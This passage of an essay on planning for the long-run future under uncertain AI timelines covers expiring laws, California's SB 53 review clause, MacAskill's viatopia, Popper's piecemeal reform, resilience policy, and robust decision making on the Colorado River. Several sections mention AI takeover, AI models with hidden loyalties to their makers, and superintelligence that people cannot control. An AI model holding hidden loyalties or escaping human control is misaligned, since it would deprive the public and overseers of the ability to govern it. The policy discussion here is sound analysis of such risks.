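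That calculation treats the book as equally valuable at every later date, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very fast change makes extreme concentration of power more likely. On the same condition, it also estimates that the future is worth 55–90% more in the 2035 case than in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by 2045. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

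These percentages are no more reliable than the judgement that one human future would be better than another, which sceptics about the far future doubt most. The note's more practical advice doesn't depend on the percentages. Detailed plans for using today's safety methods are most valuable if AI comes soon, whereas recruiting school students is most valuable if it comes late.

Spreading effort is also easier for a community than for one person, because a person who splits their time between projects may not finish any of them. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests that people in leading AI companies and key government jobs should concentrate on very early dates and school students on later ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Spreading effort only covers trajectories that somebody has thought of, and a small organisation that tries to cover all of them may do none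 of the work well.

### Laws that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists actions that might improve the long-run future, and warns that many of them may be misguided or even harmful. One is to make new commitments explicitly temporary, so that major laws and institutions lapse after, say, 20 years unless reauthorised. He thinks this is most useful where we don't yet know enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AI systems and the use of resources in space.

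Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He took the number from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any time would be dead about 19 years later. Madison replied that people would fight over property as each expiry date approached, and that a government would lose the respect that comes with age. His objection was reasonable, since few investors will pay for a power station if the law that establishes who owns it might lapse next year.

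Jefferson's number also depends on people dying. If some voters live for centuries or can copy themselves, calendar time becomes a poor measure of whether a new generation has taken over. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of "subjective" time, measured by how much work computers have done. But for minds that run a thousand times as fast as ours, 20 subjective years would pass in about a week, leaving a human parliament hardly any time to debate the law.

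MacAskill's historical example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. He says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. The permanent agreement also reduced the power of the strongest member, the American company Comsat. Comsat had started with about 61% of the ownership, but under the new terms no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board.

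But the United States wanted other countries' telephone traffic, money and goodwill, so it had reasons to give way. A country whose AI could do everything it needed might have no such reason. An expiry date gives weaker members a chance to renegotiate, but they still need something the stronger member wants.

### What California's review clause keeps open

California passed SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, in September 2025. Large developers have to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change these definitions.

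The clause gives legislators a yearly chance to notice whether algorithmic progress has moved capable models outside the law. At the rate of progress that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would need only about 10²⁵ in 2027, and the law would no longer cover it.

It is less certain that they would act in time. If the department recommends a change in January 2027 and legislators pass it that autumn as an ordinary bill, it takes effect in January 2028. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown eightfold over that year. The department can only recommend changes, so the old definitions stay if legislators do nothing.

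A law with an expiry clause lapses unless legislators renew it. Utah's legislators set their 2024 AI Policy Act to expire in May 2025. In 2025 they extended it to July 2027, and in the same session they narrowed the rule on when businesses must tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The deadline gave them a reason to review the law once they had some experience with it. In a deadlocked legislature, the same kind of clause would leave the state without the law.

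Both clauses allow a law's wording to be revised, which is somewhat useful. But a revision can't take back a model that a company has released for anyone to download, or undo the wealth and influence companies gain before the next review. Congress could also override either law. If AI concentrates power in the 2030s, a California legislator in 2040 may have the legal right to change the definitions but no practical way to make the companies comply.

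### Keeping revision possible

Several of MacAskill's other proposals would make it more likely that people can still revise their arrangements after AGI. To prevent autocracy, he wants rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Companies would test their models for hidden loyalties and limit even senior executives' access to them. A government would buy its military AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of the state would oversee it, so no single leader could command all of it. These measures resemble the separation of powers in existing constitutions, so they are among the easier proposals on the list to imagine a parliament adopting.

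His proposals on space would delay decisions that are hard to reverse. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever first used much of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. He suggests limits on claiming resources in space, which might take effect only if AI progress became explosive or the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. New laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Hardly anyone has a stake in such a clause today, so few people would oppose it, but few are likely to put much effort into passing it.

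MacAskill would also slow the transition itself. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Slower AI would help plan C by making the "fast" column less likely and by giving parliament more time to revise. In the example, only the extra time could make plan C the best choice, because a plan C that scores 2 under fast AI isn't best at any probability.

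If one country slows down, its rival may race ahead. MacAskill is cautiously optimistic, because few leaders would want an economy that doubles every six months, and because countries that monitor each other can respond to cheating. A limit on new power stations or chip factories would be easier to verify than a limit on better software. He also considers letting one country or coalition build a large lead, so that it can pause when it matters most without being overtaken. He admits that such a lead could produce the concentration of power he wants to prevent, and prefers a coalition of democracies, a global project, or a single leading country that divides power among many companies and institutions.

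### Aiming for a good position

Planners who keep their options open still need some idea of what to aim for. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this viatopia, and compares aiming for it to climbing to higher ground when lost, before choosing a direction. His provisional list of requirements includes material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

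He contrasts this with utopianism, which means designing an ideal society and working toward it. Attempts at utopia have a bad record, and people have often found their ancestors' visions of it appalling. He thinks our descendants would probably feel the same about ours.

Viatopia is a more modest goal than utopia, but it is not neutral. Scientific knowledge and technical ability help almost anyone who has them, including a dictator. MacAskill also wants a society that keeps many futures possible and is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its way of deciding. These aims will sometimes conflict. For example, a constitution that prevents every future majority from restricting free debate removes one option. Travellers know that high ground usually gives a better view because many of them have tried it. Nobody has watched a civilisation pass through superintelligence, so we have less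 reason to trust our list of good positions for a society.

### Piecemeal reform and resilience

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper proposed "piecemeal social engineering" as an alternative to utopianism. It meant fighting the most urgent evils of the present instead of pursuing the greatest ultimate good. People agree more easily that hunger or unemployment is bad than on what makes a perfect society. They can also learn more from small reforms. If a government changes only its unemployment benefit, it can compare the result with what it expected, but if it rebuilds the whole of society, it can't tell which change caused which effect. A grand plan also takes so long to carry out that its planners need strong central power to protect it from critics, which Popper thought would probably end in dictatorship.

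He accepted lasting institutions. He valued democracy largely because it lets people remove bad rulers without violence, so that they can correct the next mistake too. MacAskill wants much the same thing, but he objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and a reformer who takes them one by one has no way to decide which comes first, or whether to speed AI up or slow it down. In an online reply, Charbel Raphael suggests combining the two approaches, with a budget for the most pressing problems and viatopia as a shared aim.

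Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, have developed the most detailed near-term programme. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject calculations that start from a probability p of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate probabilities from past claims and poker players can work them out from the deck, but forecasters can't estimate p in either way. So policymakers should prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turned out to be wrong.

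"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies whose overall aim is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Many of them should help however AI develops, including protecting the free press, hiring more technical experts in government, making companies report incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. Others, such as open publication of models, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course.

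They oppose "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, because they think it relies on a single barrier. One leaked model or cheaper training method could defeat it, and society wouldn't have built other defences. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) estimates that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay the spread of powerful AI by just a few months, they argue, governments should urgently use that time to protect hospitals, power grids and schools. They point out that automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws for years, and that defenders made good use of these tools because anyone could have them.

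They acknowledge that governments haven't done this already because resilience takes years of funding and cooperation among many agencies, while an executive order against a few companies takes one signature. They see this as a reason to repair ordinary policymaking. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for resilience, as part of competing with other countries, and that framing may make it easier to fund.

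Near-term planning works best when mistakes are small, visible and reversible, and when the next problem resembles the last. It fails if the first serious mistake leaves no way to correct it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the assumptions that would make such a mistake unlikely, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. If the AI Futures Project is right, a policy of correcting errors has the same weakness as plan C.

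Resilience also poses a problem for far-future planning because it protects whatever is already there. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition of resilience as keeping a system's core functions and identity through a shock. That is welcome in a democracy, but good early-warning systems would also help an autocracy last longer. Their programme counts as a plan for better institutions in 2150 only because it includes defending the press and preventing the concentration of power.

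### Whose future is it for?

Some critics think long-run plans mostly serve the people who make them. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the race to build AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power, while its supporters use talk of safety and benefits for humanity to avoid accountability. On this view, a forecast for the year 2300 is convenient because nobody alive can check it, and anyone can claim to speak for the people it is supposed to benefit because they can't object. Popper similarly worried that utopian planners would ask one generation after another to suffer for an ideal that kept moving out of reach.

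MacAskill's list gives the critics some support. He suggests that the United States invest heavily in AI, remove unnecessary regulation and restrict chip exports to keep its lead, all of which might suit American companies very well. But those companies would have good reason to dislike other items on the list, such as paying AI systems for their work, giving allied countries more control over chip production, and limiting what executives can do with their own models.

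A plan can also serve its author's interests and still be right, just as fire insurance is often worth buying even though the insurer profits. One way to test a plan is to imagine someone else holding the power. An American who thinks the leading country should keep a large lead and slow down at the right moment can ask whether they would trust China to do the same. If not, the plan depends more on who leads than on the lead itself. The same test should apply to near-term planners, since companies that publish their models also gain when governments decide against restricting them.

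### Testing plans without probabilities

Robust decision making is a formal method for choosing plans when nobody can agree on the probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed it for what specialists call deep uncertainty. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in such cases. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain, the method uses models and data for something other than describing a best-estimate future. (This Popper is Steven, not Karl.)

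Analysts first list the plans, the uncertain facts, the goals, and a model that connects them. They then run every plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. Next they change the plan to deal with those conditions and run it again. One common way to score a plan is by its regret, which is the gap between its result in a given future and the best result that any plan achieves there:

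regret of plan s in future f = (best score in f) − (score of s in f)

In the example with a working review, the worst regret is 10 for each of plans A and B, and 3 for plan C. If fast AI prevents revision, plan C's worst regret rises to 8. Splitting the money equally between A and B then has a lower worst regret of 5, even with proportional returns, because it scores 5 in both futures. Someone who has no idea how likely fast AI is might reasonably choose the split, though it never has the highest expected score.

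The best-documented use is in managing the Colorado River, which supplies seven American states. The federal Bureau of Reclamation worked with those states to study how to manage the river over 50 years, and RAND joined the study in January 2012. The team tested the system against more than 20,000 combinations of river flow, demand and operating rules. Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, tended to fall too low when the river's flow was at the lower end of the historical range and there was also a long drought. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that saving water in cities and on farms and desalinating groundwater consistently improved results. More expensive options, such as desalinating seawater, might become necessary in harsher futures.

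This led to an adaptive plan. *Iterative Steps of Robust Decision Making* describes such plans as a set of near-term actions, signposts to monitor, and further actions to take only if a signpost shows they are needed. Planners can then avoid an expensive mistake today without ignoring that they may need the expensive option later.

*Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the unexpected severity and length of the drought as evidence of how uncertain the river's future is. The method could show the states which measures worked in most futures, but it didn't settle their disagreement about who should go without water. The states had been sharing the shortages under temporary guidelines from 2007 that run out in 2026, and in November 2025 they missed a federal deadline to agree on a replacement.

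Applying the method to AI and institutions would be much harder, since nobody can model a parliament as well as hydrologists can model a reservoir. Analysts can also test only the futures they have thought of. If they judged a plan by how many of those futures it works in, they could reintroduce probabilities without noticing, because adding more fast-AI cases would make plans for fast AI look better.

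It could still help a government find out how its plan would fail. In the pension example, plan C fails when the owners of AI escape taxation before parliament can respond. The government could therefore give each citizen a small stake in the country's capital now and treat labour's share of income as a signpost. A law already in force would enlarge the stakes automatically if that share fell below an agreed level. This would avoid a vote that the owners might block, but the law would be harder for later citizens to change.
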